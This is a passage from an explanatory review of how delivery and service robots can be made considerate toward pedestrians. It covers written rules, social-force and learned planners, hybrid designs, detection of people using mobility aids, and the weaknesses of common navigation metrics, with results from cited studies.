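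Engineers don't have to write every formula by hand. Tumova and colleagues describe tools that translate structured English into formulas, and recent work that uses language models to do so. *From Language to Logic* (2026) proposes a design that would turn plain-language safety rules for robots into signal temporal logic. In *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025), Wang, Ike and colleagues used a related kind of logic to guide a language model that steers a robot, and they report fewer broken norms, especially in crowds. The doorway example shows why someone should still check the result, since a faithful translation can carry over an unnoticed mistake from the original sentence.

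### A controller built on social forces

In July 2026, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Crowd*, presented a controller that combines several of these methods. Twenty times a second, it searches for the best speeds and turns over the next two seconds. For each candidate, it uses the social force model to predict how people nearby would react. It then chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

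J = J_obstacles + J_goal + J_motion + J_social

The first three terms keep the robot away from obstacles, draw it toward its goal and make its movement smooth. The social term has three parts. One rises as the robot gets closer to people. Another, called social work, adds up the squares of the social forces that the robot exerts on people, which penalizes plans that depend on making them move aside. This partly answers the worry that cooperative planners leave bystanders to do the avoiding. The third part discourages the robot from heading toward the nearest person and, when their paths cross, from turning in front of them instead of behind.

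Trepella and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, with 30 runs in each of nine scenarios. Three scenarios were in an open space with four or eight people, and six were in corridors and small rooms. They compared the controller with other methods, including two standard ROS planners, MPPI and DWB, each with a cost layer around people.

| Method | Success in open space | Success in corridors and rooms | Average closest distance to a person |
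|---|---|---|---|
| New controller | 100% | 97% | 1.24 m |
| Same controller without social forces or social costs | 100% | 81% | 1.10 m |
| MPPI with cost layer | 99% | 91% | 1.17 m |
| DWB with cost layer | 100% | 42% | 1.19 m |
| Social force model alone | 100% | 31% | 1.25 m |
| ORCA | 81% | 16% | 1.20 m |

The new controller took 18.5 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 16.6 seconds for the version without the social parts. But it kept the robot 14 cm farther from people at the closest point, and its social work score was 13% lower.

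The two planners with the same cost layer had success rates of 91% and 42% in corridors, so a robot's behavior depends on its planner as well as on the written norm. ORCA and the social force model did badly in corridors on their own, which suggests that rules for avoiding people need to be combined with a capable planner.

Trepella and colleagues also added the social costs one at a time, in the crowded open space. The closeness and social work terms each brought a gradual improvement, and the heading term brought the largest. This suggests that the direction a robot takes around people matters at least as much as a penalty for being near them. The comparison can't show how much the social force predictions contributed, because the first step added them together with the closeness term.

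These results are promising but only moderately strong evidence that the controller treats people well. No real person or robot took part, and the researchers left the problem of errors in detecting people for later work. They also calculated the social work score from the same force model that the controller uses to keep that score low. The distances are more independent evidence, but on distance the controller did no better than the social force model alone.

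### When rules conflict

Two sensible rules can be impossible to follow together. Suppose engineers add a second doorway rule requiring the robot to enter within three seconds of the doorway clearing, so that it doesn't hold up the people behind it. If another person steps in one second after the first has left, and stays there, the robot has to break one of the rules. This kind of conflict is easy to spot with two rules but much harder with fifty.

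Software can search for such conflicts. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) write norms in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless". Their example is a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. A checking tool found that if the person refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, the second rule can forbid the call that the first requires.

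Another tool found a more troubling fault. The rule forbade the robot to call for help without the person's agreement, even if the person was unconscious and urgently needed it. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute and limited it to responsive people, so the robot also needed to be able to tell whether a person was responsive. A sidewalk rule could fail in the same way. A robot that keeps going unless a pedestrian signals it to stop would keep going toward a blind person who doesn't know it is there.

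Such tools can also check whether a robot's design follows its rules. In one test, the engineers had let the care robot finish fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the call for help came too late. A similar check on a delivery robot could reveal whether its software would resume the route after knocking someone down.

Even the word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that logicians often read it as "or". A robot told to wait unless someone waves it on would then satisfy the rule by waiting forever, even while the person waved. The paper recommends an explicit "if, then, else", which would make the robot go when the person waves.

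Engineers can settle many conflicts by ranking the rules, for example by putting the rule about occupied doorways above the three-second limit. Getting people to agree on the ranking is harder. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the people consulted may interpret the same value differently and never reach a consensus. Leaving the choice implicit in a planner's weights doesn't settle the disagreement either, and a written ranking at least lets people see what they disagree about.

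### Local customs and unwritten exceptions

The ROS add-on also includes a layer that makes the robot always pass on a person's left. This suits places where people keep to the right, but would put the robot on the wrong side where they keep left. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) separate an abstract norm from its meaning in a particular place. A company could then use the rule "pass on the customary side" everywhere, with a local setting that defines the side. Someone would still have to find out what the custom is, and people follow such norms implicitly, according to *ACME* (2026), which presents a dataset on navigation in several cultures.

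Even a rule that correctly follows local custom may matter less than engineers expect. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes a hallway experiment in which robot and person passed on the conventional side in 69% of encounters. Two versions of the robot gave no early sign of which side they would take, so the person usually decided. Encounters with these versions followed the convention 81% and 76% of the time, but people rated them lowest. A third version chose its side at random but showed its choice early. It followed the convention only about half the time, yet robot and person coordinated better. This result is a reason to write a different rule, such as "show which side you will take before the person has to choose", rather than to give up on rules.

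Exceptions are harder to write down. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for unspoken norms, tests whether an agent goes to the end of a line before asking for service. That rule suits a robot collecting an order at a counter. But if the line stretches across the sidewalk and the robot only needs to get past, it should go around the end or wait for someone to open a gap instead of joining the line. If the person at the end is in a wheelchair beside the curb, the robot may not be able to go around.

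Engineers can add each exception as they discover it, but they can't know when the list is complete. Calinescu and colleagues treat this as an open problem and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. But an incomplete set of rules can still be useful. A rule against stopping on curb ramps would protect wheelchair users even if the robot had no rule for street musicians.

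### Knowing when a rule applies

A rule about wheelchairs helps only if the robot can recognize a wheelchair. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) tested how well software recognizes people who use mobility aids. They filmed graduate students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, labeled more than 28,000 images and trained seven detection programs on some of them. They measured each program's average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises when the program locates and categorizes people correctly and falls when it gives false alarms.

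The best program for each category scored 72% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 52% for people using walkers, 44% for pedestrians without an aid and 14% for cane users. The programs often misclassified cane users as pedestrians without an aid, possibly because canes are thin. They also confused wheelchair users with people using walkers.

A delivery robot's results could be better or worse. The study's camera was on a pole 4 m high. A robot's camera would see a cane from closer up, but other people would hide it more often. None of the students normally used the aids, and the programs had the advantage of training in the same parking lot where Liu and colleagues tested them. The canes were walking aids, so the scores don't measure how well software detects the white canes that blind people use, although those are thin too. Software may also detect everyone in a line of people but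 miss that they are waiting together.

When a robot's software detects a person but misses their cane, the robot applies its rule for ordinary pedestrians, so much depends on how considerate that rule is. Engineers can make the more careful treatment the default and relax it only when the software classifies the person, with high confidence, as able to step aside easily. The operator loses a little time on narrow stretches, but cane users get the extra room even when the software misses their canes.

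Engineers can also write rules for what a robot should do when it is uncertain. Tumova and colleagues give an example in which a robot must move slowly whenever it is too uncertain of its position. A doorway rule could work similarly, by making the robot wait until the chance that someone is in the doorway is below, say, 5%. Such rules help only if the software can detect its uncertainty. They might not have stopped the Serve robot that hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago.

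The default also has to favor the person, not just reduce the robot's movement. A robot that stops whenever it is in doubt can block a curb ramp while a wheelchair user waits in the road, even though that rule is easy to write and check. A better default is to slow down and keep clear of ramps, doorways and the path the person is taking. Ramps and doorways don't move, so the robot can find them on a map without recognizing them each time. This only works if the map is accurate, and Starship said the map was wrong in Pittsburgh.

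## Can robots learn consideration from people?

Engineers can write rules for ramps and doorways because they can name them in advance, but much of what people do when they pass one another was never written down. Someone getting through a line outside a café slows down, catches a person's eye and edges forward, and that person steps back. An engineer would struggle to specify every distance and pause, but a recording can capture many of them. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) argue in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* that social navigation is easier to demonstrate than to write as a formula.

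Engineers can teach a robot to be considerate in three main ways. They can train it to copy demonstrations, infer from people's behavior what those people were trying to avoid, or let it practice among simulated people and reward it for behaving well.

### Copying a human driver

For SCAND, four people steered robots around the University of Texas at Austin with a joystick, walking about 2 m behind them. Two of the drivers were the paper's first two authors. They drove a wheeled robot, Jackal, and a four-legged one, Spot, at busy times of day, including on two football game days. The dataset contains 138 trips totaling 8.7 hours and 25 miles (40 km). It includes lidar and camera data, the drivers' joystick commands, and labels for 12 kinds of situation, such as overtaking and crossing a line of people.

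The simplest way to learn from such data is behavior cloning. A neural network receives two seconds of sensor data and predicts what the driver did next, both the path over the next 10 m and the next 20 joystick commands. The training software then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = average of (predicted − demonstrated)²

Karnan and colleagues tested the cloned policy on trips they had held back from training. Its path differed from the driver's by 0.26 m on average, compared with 1.25 m for move_base, a standard ROS planner with no rules about people. They then had 14 people meet Spot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking toward it. The participants rated the cloned policy 4.4 out of 5 for consideration and 4.7 for safety, and rated move_base 2.9 on both.

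This is good evidence that people notice and like the copied behavior in a simple encounter. It doesn't show that copying works better than written social rules, because move_base had no such rules. The cloned policy also received move_base's planned path and speed as inputs, so it partly depended on a written planner. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, reports the same trial, so it isn't additional evidence.

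The drivers also had different styles. Another network could tell two of them apart from ten seconds of data with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive. This variety can cause trouble for cloning, because if one driver passes a standing person 1 m to the left and another passes 1 m to the right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes straight through the person.

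### Working backward to a cost function

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function that would explain what people did. Engineers first list features that might matter, such as delay and closeness. The software guesses a weight for each one, works out which paths those weights favor, compares them with the paths people took and adjusts the weights until the two match as well as possible. A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the lowest cost:

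probability of a path ∝ e^(−cost)

On the narrow sidewalk described earlier, a robot could wait for 8 seconds or pass a walker at full speed, with an intrusion of 1. If w is the weight on intrusion, waiting has a penalty of 8 and passing has a penalty of w. Suppose people driving the robot wait three times as often as they pass. Then e^(w − 8) = 3, so w is about 9.1. Their choices imply that sparing someone that intrusion is worth about nine seconds.

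A city council could read and question that weight, but not the millions of unlabeled numbers in a typical cloned network. However, the method can find weights only for features engineers have listed. If most drivers slowed down instead of waiting or passing at full speed, no value of w would make slowing down the most likely choice, just as no weight made the planner slow down. The software would still return a weight, so an engineer would have to notice the poor fit and change the formula, perhaps by squaring the intrusion scores.

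The method also needs suitable recordings. Karnan and colleagues note that an earlier study by Kretzschmar and colleagues used only one hour of recordings. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, suggest using inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that suit a particular context.

### Practicing with a reward

In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries movements, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and gradually learns to favor those that bring the most total reward. It can make millions of mistakes without hurting anyone, but a person still has to decide what earns a reward or penalty.

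A paper from August 2026 shows what this involves. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, give the robot 10 points for reaching its goal and take away 10 for a collision. After every other step, it receives:

reward = P − 15 × (C_now − C_before)

P is how many meters closer to its goal the robot has come, and C is a score between 0 and 1 for its intrusion on the people nearby. To calculate C, the software first surrounds each person with a field that depends on the distance d from them:

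φ(d) = sum of A × e^(−(d − μ)²/2σ²) over four zones

The zones take their names from Hall's. For each one, μ is its typical distance, σ is its spread and A is its importance.

| Zone | μ | σ | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

The field is 0.62 at the person's center, 0.42 at 0.45 m and 0.22 at 1 m. To calculate C, the software adds up everyone's fields, compresses the total so that it stays below 1, and takes a weighted average over the area within 5 m of the robot.

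The robot learns its movements, but people defined nearly everything that counts as considerate behavior. They chose the zones, ranked their importance and set the factor of 15, which makes a rise of 0.1 in C as bad as losing 1.5 m of progress. These hand-made rules are now in the reward instead of the planner. The distances also differ from Hall's, since the "public" zone centers on 2.6 m, which he classed as social.

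Because the formula rewards or penalizes changes in C, the robot gets back most of what it lost once it moves away. If C rises by 0.1, the robot loses 1.5 points, and when C falls again, it gains 1.5. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so if the robot moves away ten steps later, the gain is worth about 1.36 points. Its net loss for the whole intrusion is then only 0.14 points, the equivalent of 14 cm of progress.

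The term still had a clear effect in simulation, probably because it gave the robot immediate feedback. Soualhi and colleagues added it to two existing learning methods and tested them in a corridor with 15 simulated people. The average closest distance to a person rose from 0.16 to 0.67 m with the first method and from 0.19 to 0.71 m with the second, and trips took one to two seconds longer. But the robots still hit someone in 23% of runs with the first method, down from 27%, and in 20% with the second, down from 38%. The distances also come only from runs in which the robot reached its goal.

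Soualhi and colleagues acknowledge that a reward encourages good behavior but does not guarantee it. They have not yet tested the policies on a real robot or asked people which behavior they prefer. They got better results with round zones than with zones aligned with a person's direction of travel, and they attribute this to round zones being easier to learn from. This result supports training with round zones, but it does not show that people care equally about every direction.

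### Learning to detect people and steer together

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, October 2026) presents JESSI, a system that converts lidar readings directly into speeds and turns. One part of its network estimates where people are, how fast they are moving and how certain each estimate is. Another part combines those estimates with the lidar data to choose a movement.

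JESSI's training has three stages. First, the detection part learns to detect simulated people, which takes about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Next, the steering part spends ten minutes learning to copy an existing planner. Finally, the robot practices with rewards for about seven hours. The multi-task version adjusts both parts during this last stage, so that detection can improve where it matters most for steering, while the frozen version leaves the detection part unchanged.

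Van Der Meer and colleagues compared JESSI with other planners in nine kinds of simulated scenario. All the planners received the same lidar data, and JESSI's detection part supplied people's positions to the planners that needed them.

| Method | Reached goal | Hit an obstacle | Ran out of time | Share of trip more than 0.5 m from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI, multi-task | 94.2% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 90.1% |
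| JESSI, frozen detection | 95.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 87.9% |
| Simple learned policy | 86.3% | 12.6% | 0.9% | 87.6% |
| Simple learned policy with a written limit | 92.9% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 85.0% |
| DWA (written) | 67.9% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 79.7% |
| MPPI (written) | 73.0% | 0.4% | 26.5% | 87.7% |
| MPPI with a collision-risk cost (written) | 79.6% | 1.8% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

Each of these planners hit a person in at most 0.2% of runs. JESSI reached its goal far more often than the written planners, but the written planner with a collision-risk cost kept its distance from people best. That planner ran out of time in nearly a fifth of runs, partly because it froze when it was uncertain where people would go. Multi-task training improved distance only a little and slightly lowered the success rate.

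The comparison favors the learned policies somewhat, because JESSI was trained in the same simulator and on six of the nine kinds of scenario. Its reward also sets a very lenient norm, penalizing closeness only when the robot comes within 20 cm of a person. Van Der Meer and colleagues also ran JESSI on two small real robots, but they don't report how people felt about it.

Kabir and Mysorewala's December 2025 survey compares more than 100 works on reinforcement learning for social navigation and sorts the methods into three families. Value-based methods estimate the total future reward of each available movement and choose the one with the highest estimate. They suit a short list of options, such as left, right and wait, but can make a robot move jerkily. Policy-based methods choose speeds and turns directly, which allows finer control. Actor-critic methods, including JESSI, train one network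 to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

In their survey, Kabir and Mysorewala conclude that reinforcement learning significantly improves safety and human acceptance over traditional approaches, but only about half of the works they reviewed had tested their method on a physical robot. While 65% reported how often the robot reached its goal, only 30% reported the distance it kept from people, and 1.9% measured how natural its movement was. They also found that policies tend to do well in the kind of crowd they trained on and fail in unfamiliar ones.

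### Asking a general model about the scene

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, could supply knowledge that a small robot dataset lacks. Such models learn from huge collections of images and text, so one may recognize a line at a bus stop without examples from a delivery robot. An engineer could send it a camera image and ask whether the people ahead are waiting, talking or about to cross, and what a considerate person would do. The answer could change the planner's settings, for example by raising the penalty for driving between two people who are talking.

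Speed is one difficulty. Kabir and Mysorewala point out that transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, can combine vision and language but need a lot of computation, while most robots carry only small computers. If a model took two seconds to answer, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 3 m in the meantime. The model could therefore judge things that change slowly, such as where a line of people ends, while a faster planner reacted to someone stepping out of a doorway.

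The answer can also be wrong. A model might describe a group as waiting for a bus when one of them is about to step into the robot's path, and a fluent explanation could make the mistake harder to spot. The success of Wang and colleagues' logic-guided system is a reason to treat the model's output as advice to the planner and to enforce the speed and distance limits regardless.

### What the data leave out

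The people in Soualhi and colleagues' simulator follow ORCA, so a robot they can see may learn to leave half of the avoiding to them. Van Der Meer and colleagues prevented this by making the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so that it had to do all the avoiding. But the robot then never practiced with anyone who made room for it, so it might wait or take a detour even after two friends have moved into single file to let it through.

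Engineers can also vary how the simulated people behave. Jafari and colleagues cite work by Sen and colleagues, who got better results when they trained robots among simulated people who behaved in more varied ways than when they trained them only among pedestrians controlled by ORCA, a collision-avoidance algorithm.

A policy cloned from demonstrations learns the drivers' habits, good and bad. If a driver pushes through a line of people, the policy learns to do the same. Karnan and colleagues warn that their dataset may reflect local customs, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left. The label "socially compliant" also rests on the drivers' judgment, with no ratings from the people they passed. Those people could see someone walking behind the robot with a joystick, and may have made room for that person or felt safer because a human was in charge. They might react differently to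 a robot that drove the same way but traveled alone.

A company could reduce these problems by asking passers-by to rate the drives and leaving out the ones they disliked. It could also record the driver from farther away. Both would take more work than collecting trips, and passers-by would have to give up some of their time.

People who rarely appear in a robot's training data have little influence on what it learns. The people in SCAND were mostly students and university staff, and none of its 12 labels covers children, wheelchair users or people with canes. Suppose 1% of the encounters in a dataset involve a wheelchair user, and a network's errors are equally large in all encounters. Eliminating every error around wheelchair users would reduce the network's average error by only 1%, so training to reduce that average does little to correct those errors.

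Simulation doesn't solve this automatically. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, every person was a disk 0.6 m wide, which is narrower than a typical wheelchair and much shorter from front to back. Engineers can easily add larger, slower figures to a simulator or give more weight to errors around them, but someone has to choose that weight, and the choice is another written norm.

The behavior of a learned policy is also hard to inspect. If a robot running a cloned network passes a wheelchair too fast, engineers have no written rule to check. Retraining the network on more wheelchair encounters might fix the fault but change how the robot treats everyone else. Jafari and colleagues add that standard learned policies come with no mathematical proof that the robot's motion will stay within bounds, because they have no explicit formula to analyze. Raj, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking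 Social Robot Navigation* (2023) that, as far as they knew, most service robots in real use still ran written planners for reasons like these.

This objection applies only partly to JESSI, because it outputs its estimates of where people are. After a near miss, an engineer could check whether it had detected the person. If it had, the engineer still wouldn't know why it passed so close.

### Letting a written limit overrule the network

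A hybrid planner can use the network to generate a movement and then check it against a written limit. Under the earlier rule, a robot's speed toward an occupied doorway can't exceed (d − 1.5) m/s, where d is its distance from the doorway in meters. If the network's output is 1.2 m/s from 2 m away, the planner cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. A city could inspect the limit without understanding the network, and the network could still determine how to approach, which side to take and when to wait.

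The table of JESSI results includes a test of this idea. The written limit rules out speeds and turns that would take the robot's next movement into anything the lidar has just measured. Adding it to the simple learned policy cut collisions with obstacles from 12.6% of runs to 1.5%, but didn't make the robot more considerate. The share of runs that timed out rose from 0.9% to 5.4%, and the robot spent slightly more of its trips within half a meter of people. In a second, more open setting, the share of the trip spent more than half a meter from people fell from 87% to 81%.

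A limit also depends on the robot's sensors, which may miss clean glass. A limit that only slows or stops the robot could leave it on a curb ramp, so engineers would need to limit where it may stop as well.

Raj and colleagues built a different kind of hybrid, in which a written planner drives most of the time. They trained a classifier to predict when that planner's path would differ too much from a human driver's. In those cases, a cloned policy takes over. The predictable planner therefore handles ordinary stretches, but the cloned policy drives in the hardest encounters, where a separate safety limit would be most useful.

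### Written and learned planners under the same conditions

Before building the hybrid, Raj and colleagues tested how often hand-written planners already behave like people. They played back SCAND's sensor data to four planners and compared each planned path with the one the human driver took. They measured the difference using the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. The best planner was move_base, even though it was the only one without social rules. It stayed within 1 m of the driver's path in about 80% of cases.

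In about 5% of cases, the written planners were more than 3 m off. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and found that many called for reasoning the planners lacked, such as approaching a line carefully and expecting people to make room. The cloned policy matched the drivers better than move_base did on SCAND trips outside the policy's training data. But it performed much worse in new encounters that the team staged in a laboratory, where move_base did as well as before.

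The 80% figure is less reassuring for bystanders than it sounds, because a difference of 1 m can decide which side of a person the robot passes on. On a sidewalk 1.8 m wide, 1 m is more than half the width. The measure also ignores timing, so a robot that followed the driver's exact path at twice the speed would get a perfect score.

Raj and colleagues then ran move_base, the cloned policy and the hybrid on both Jackal and Spot, and asked people to score them. Higher scores are better.

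| Robot and encounter | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid scored highest in four of the six encounters and came within 0.2 points of the best in the other two. The cloned policy never came first. Averaged over each robot's three encounters, the hybrid beat the better of the other two methods by about 0.4 points on Jackal and 0.3 on Spot. This is the most direct evidence that combining the two approaches can suit people better than either alone, although several of the gaps are small compared with the spread in the scores.

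The results also weaken the apparent case for cloning from the first SCAND trial. In that trial, people strongly preferred a cloned policy on Spot when they stood in its way or walked toward it. Here, they slightly preferred move_base when Spot approached head-on. In the doorway tests, cloning ranked well behind move_base on Jackal but slightly ahead of it on Spot. A company therefore can't assume that a policy people like on one robot will suit another.

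These ratings don't show whether hand-written or learned planners are more considerate in general, because both planners tested were simple. The hand-written one had no rules about people, and the learned one was a basic behavior-cloning policy trained on a single dataset. A fairer test would compare a hand-written controller that accounts for people with a policy like JESSI, on the same robot at the same speed, and would include people who use wheelchairs or canes.

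Comparing results across papers can't replace testing the robots in the same experiment. Jafari and colleagues report that their time-based social force robot came no closer than 0.99 m to people on average, compared with 0.59 m for Sen and colleagues' learned policy. But the robots in the two studies moved at different speeds, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the figures come from separate experiments.

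*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), an attempt at a shared experiment with real people, was meant to include learned policies but ended up without any. Most of those trained with social costs worked badly in real-world conditions. The written planners made 20 decisions a second on the robot's computer, but a popular publicly available model made only one every two seconds. At that rate, a delivery robot moving at 6 km/h would travel more than 3 m between decisions.

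## Do the usual metrics measure what bystanders experience?

Researchers usually judge planners by a few scores that software calculates from the recorded paths of the robot and the people near it. Some scores measure how well the robot did its task, and others measure how close it came to people. They are easy to calculate and repeatable, but the common ones measure little of what people had to do in response to the robot. An operator could still present these scores to a city council as evidence that its robots behave well.

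### The common scores

Francis and colleagues recommend 19 such scores. The simplest, the success rate, is the share of trips on which the robot reaches its goal. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, also takes detours into account:

SPL = average of S × L* / max(L, L*)

S is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't, L is the length of its path, and L* is the length of the shortest possible path. A robot that drives 110 m instead of 100 m to go around a group of friends scores 0.91, while one that drives straight through the group scores 1.

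The human collisions metric is the number of times the robot touches a person during a trip, though many papers instead report the share of trips that end in a collision. Minimum distance is the closest the robot comes to anyone during the trip.

Time to collision is how soon the robot and a person would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. If software treats them as two circles, it is the earliest time t at which:

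|r + v × t| = r₁ + r₂

Here r is the person's position relative to the robot, v is their relative velocity, and r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the circles. If they are heading straight at each other, t is the gap between them divided by their closing speed. A trip's score is the lowest value of t reached. Unlike the projected time to collision in the Taiwanese experiments, t is undefined when the two will miss each other, so a robot could pass a wheelchair user at full speed with 0.3 m to spare without affecting the score.

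Space compliance measures how much of a trip the robot spends close to people. In Francis and colleagues' definition, it is:

space compliance = time nearer to a person than the threshold / total time

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A robot that goes from a steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² within 0.2 seconds has a jerk of 10 m/s³. A robot with low jerk makes fewer sudden movements that bystanders have to react to.

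Kabir and Mysorewala counted how many of the papers they surveyed reported each metric. Success rate appeared in 65%, collision rate in 57%, travel time in 34%, the distance between robot and people in 30%, and a measure of comfort or intrusion in 27%. Scores for yielding and for behavior in lines appeared only once or twice. Many papers therefore test whether the robot arrives without hitting anyone, but not whether people could keep their own path or felt at ease.

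### Surveys, formulas and learned scores

Francis and colleagues also classify metrics by where they come from. Surveyed metrics come from people, usually through questionnaires and sometimes through sensors that record their reactions. Hand-crafted metrics are formulas, like the ones above. Learned metrics come from software that researchers train on people's ratings of past trips to predict how people would rate a new one.

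Francis and colleagues consider surveys arguably the best way to measure social navigation, and they call ratings from people who directly experienced an encounter the gold standard. But surveys are expensive, and small ones can give results that other researchers can't reproduce. Long questionnaires also get less reliable answers, and filling one out on a sidewalk would take a bystander longer than most encounters with a robot. Francis and colleagues therefore suggest using formulas to weed out bad planners in simulation, learned metrics to help improve the rest, and validated surveys to judge how people experience the result.

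Some researchers at the symposium that led to their paper described robots that rarely collided with their developers but then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realizing it, to keep out of the way, so the low collision count made the robots look more careful than they were. A delivery company could misjudge its robots in the same way in a neighborhood where residents have got used to stepping aside.

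Standard formulas can also score a robot too low. Francis and colleagues point out that these formulas add nothing to the score for sounds or lights that signal what the robot is about to do.

### One name, opposite meanings

A space compliance of 90% can be very good or very bad, depending on the definition. Francis and colleagues define it as the share of the trip that the robot spends too close to people. In the JESSI results, Van Der Meer and colleagues use the same name for the share spent more than 0.5 m from everyone, so 90% is a good score. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, also counts the time spent at a distance. Soualhi and colleagues use the similar name "social compliance" for the share of time within 0.25 m or 0.45 m of a person, and *FLUX* (2026) uses it for the share within 1.2 m.

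The result also depends on which points the distance is measured between. On the 1.8 m sidewalk from the earlier example, the gap between the robot and the wheelchair user is 0.3 m, which fails a 0.5 m threshold measured edge to edge. But their centers are 0.95 m apart, so the same pass meets a 0.5 m threshold measured center to center. This robot would hit a wheelchair beside it before failing the center-to-center test, because the two touch when their centers are 0.65 m apart.

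*From Cognition to Precognition* (2024) allows for body size by setting the threshold at 1.0 m for a robot with a radius of 0.25 m and people with a radius of 0.3 m. This distance is measured between centers, so it leaves a gap of 0.45 m between the edges of the robot and the person. Trepella and colleagues measured from edge to edge in *RESONATE*. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) measures from the edge of a person's shoes to the edge of the robot. That suits people on foot, but a wheelchair user's wheels are often closer to the robot than their shoes are.

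Even "collision" and "jerk" have more than one meaning. *FLUX* counts every approach within 0.45 m as a collision, as a stand-in for physical risk, so its counts can't sensibly be compared with counts of actual contact. Huang and colleagues' jerk score measures how quickly the curvature of the robot's path changes. A robot that brakes hard while moving in a straight line would therefore get a perfect score, even though a person behind it might walk into it.

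Researchers can use any of these definitions to compare planners within one experiment. But different papers may use different definitions, so a city or company comparing their scores needs to know, at a minimum, each score's threshold, the points between which the researchers measured, and whether higher is better.

### Trips and moments that don't count

Soualhi and colleagues left failed trips out of their social scores. They report collisions and timeouts separately, and argue that failed trips, which are often shorter and end abruptly, would distort the other scores. In *RESONATE*, Trepella and colleagues instead used every run, because a robot affects the people around it whether or not it reaches its destination.

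The choice of metric matters in Soualhi and colleagues' corridor tests. One of the rewards they used for comparison penalized a robot for closing in on people quickly. With the first learning method, this raised the average closest distance from 0.16 to 0.35 m, but the share of runs in which the robot hit someone also rose, from 27% to 37%. Anyone who looked only at distance would conclude that the robot had become more considerate. Both results appear in the same table, but readers have to combine them.

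In the easy episodes of Huang and colleagues' benchmark, a learned policy called NavDP kept at least 0.5 m from people 97% of the time, compared with 91% for human operators. But NavDP collided with people in 47.5% of episodes, and the operators did so in 2.5%. A robot and a person heading toward each other at the speeds involved cover the last half meter in half a second or less, so even a crash barely affects a score based on time. The simulated people followed fixed paths without making way for the robot, so some may have walked into it.

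Counting only collisions with people can be just as misleading. In the hard episodes, a policy called NoMaD hit nobody, but it reached its goal in only 3% of them and crashed into walls or other fixed objects in 96%. A robot that crashes early has less chance to hit a person.

Scores based on time can even reward fast passes. Suppose the robot and the wheelchair user are modeled as circles that pass with a gap of 0.3 m while she travels at 5 km/h. The robot spends about 0.2 seconds within half a meter of her if it travels at 18 km/h, 0.4 seconds at 6 km/h, and 0.9 seconds if it stops at the edge to let her pass. The fastest pass therefore gets the best space compliance score, although the evidence on comfort favors slowing down when the gap is small. On a 20-minute delivery, all three scores would round to 99.9% or better.

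Averages can hide a bad encounter in the same way. If a robot passes 59 people at 1.5 m and a blind man at 0.1 m, its average closest distance is 1.48 m. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of results, for example in a histogram, because outliers matter when consistency is important, as with safety. An operator could also report the distances for its closest 1% of passes, which would be harder to improve by driving more miles on empty sidewalks.

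### Comparing scores with people's judgments

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested whether common scores agree with human ratings. They recorded a real robot among people in a laboratory in Turin, with three runs in each of eight situations, including passing, overtaking, crossing a group's path and meeting someone around a blind corner. The robot moved at up to 0.6 m/s, and they varied its settings between runs to make it more or less considerate.

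Seventy people aged 20 to 60 from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the 24 runs. Almost half knew little about robotics. They rated each run from 1 to 5 on how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and on how well it anticipated possible collisions. Their ratings clearly distinguished the three runs in every situation, which gave the scores a real pattern to match.

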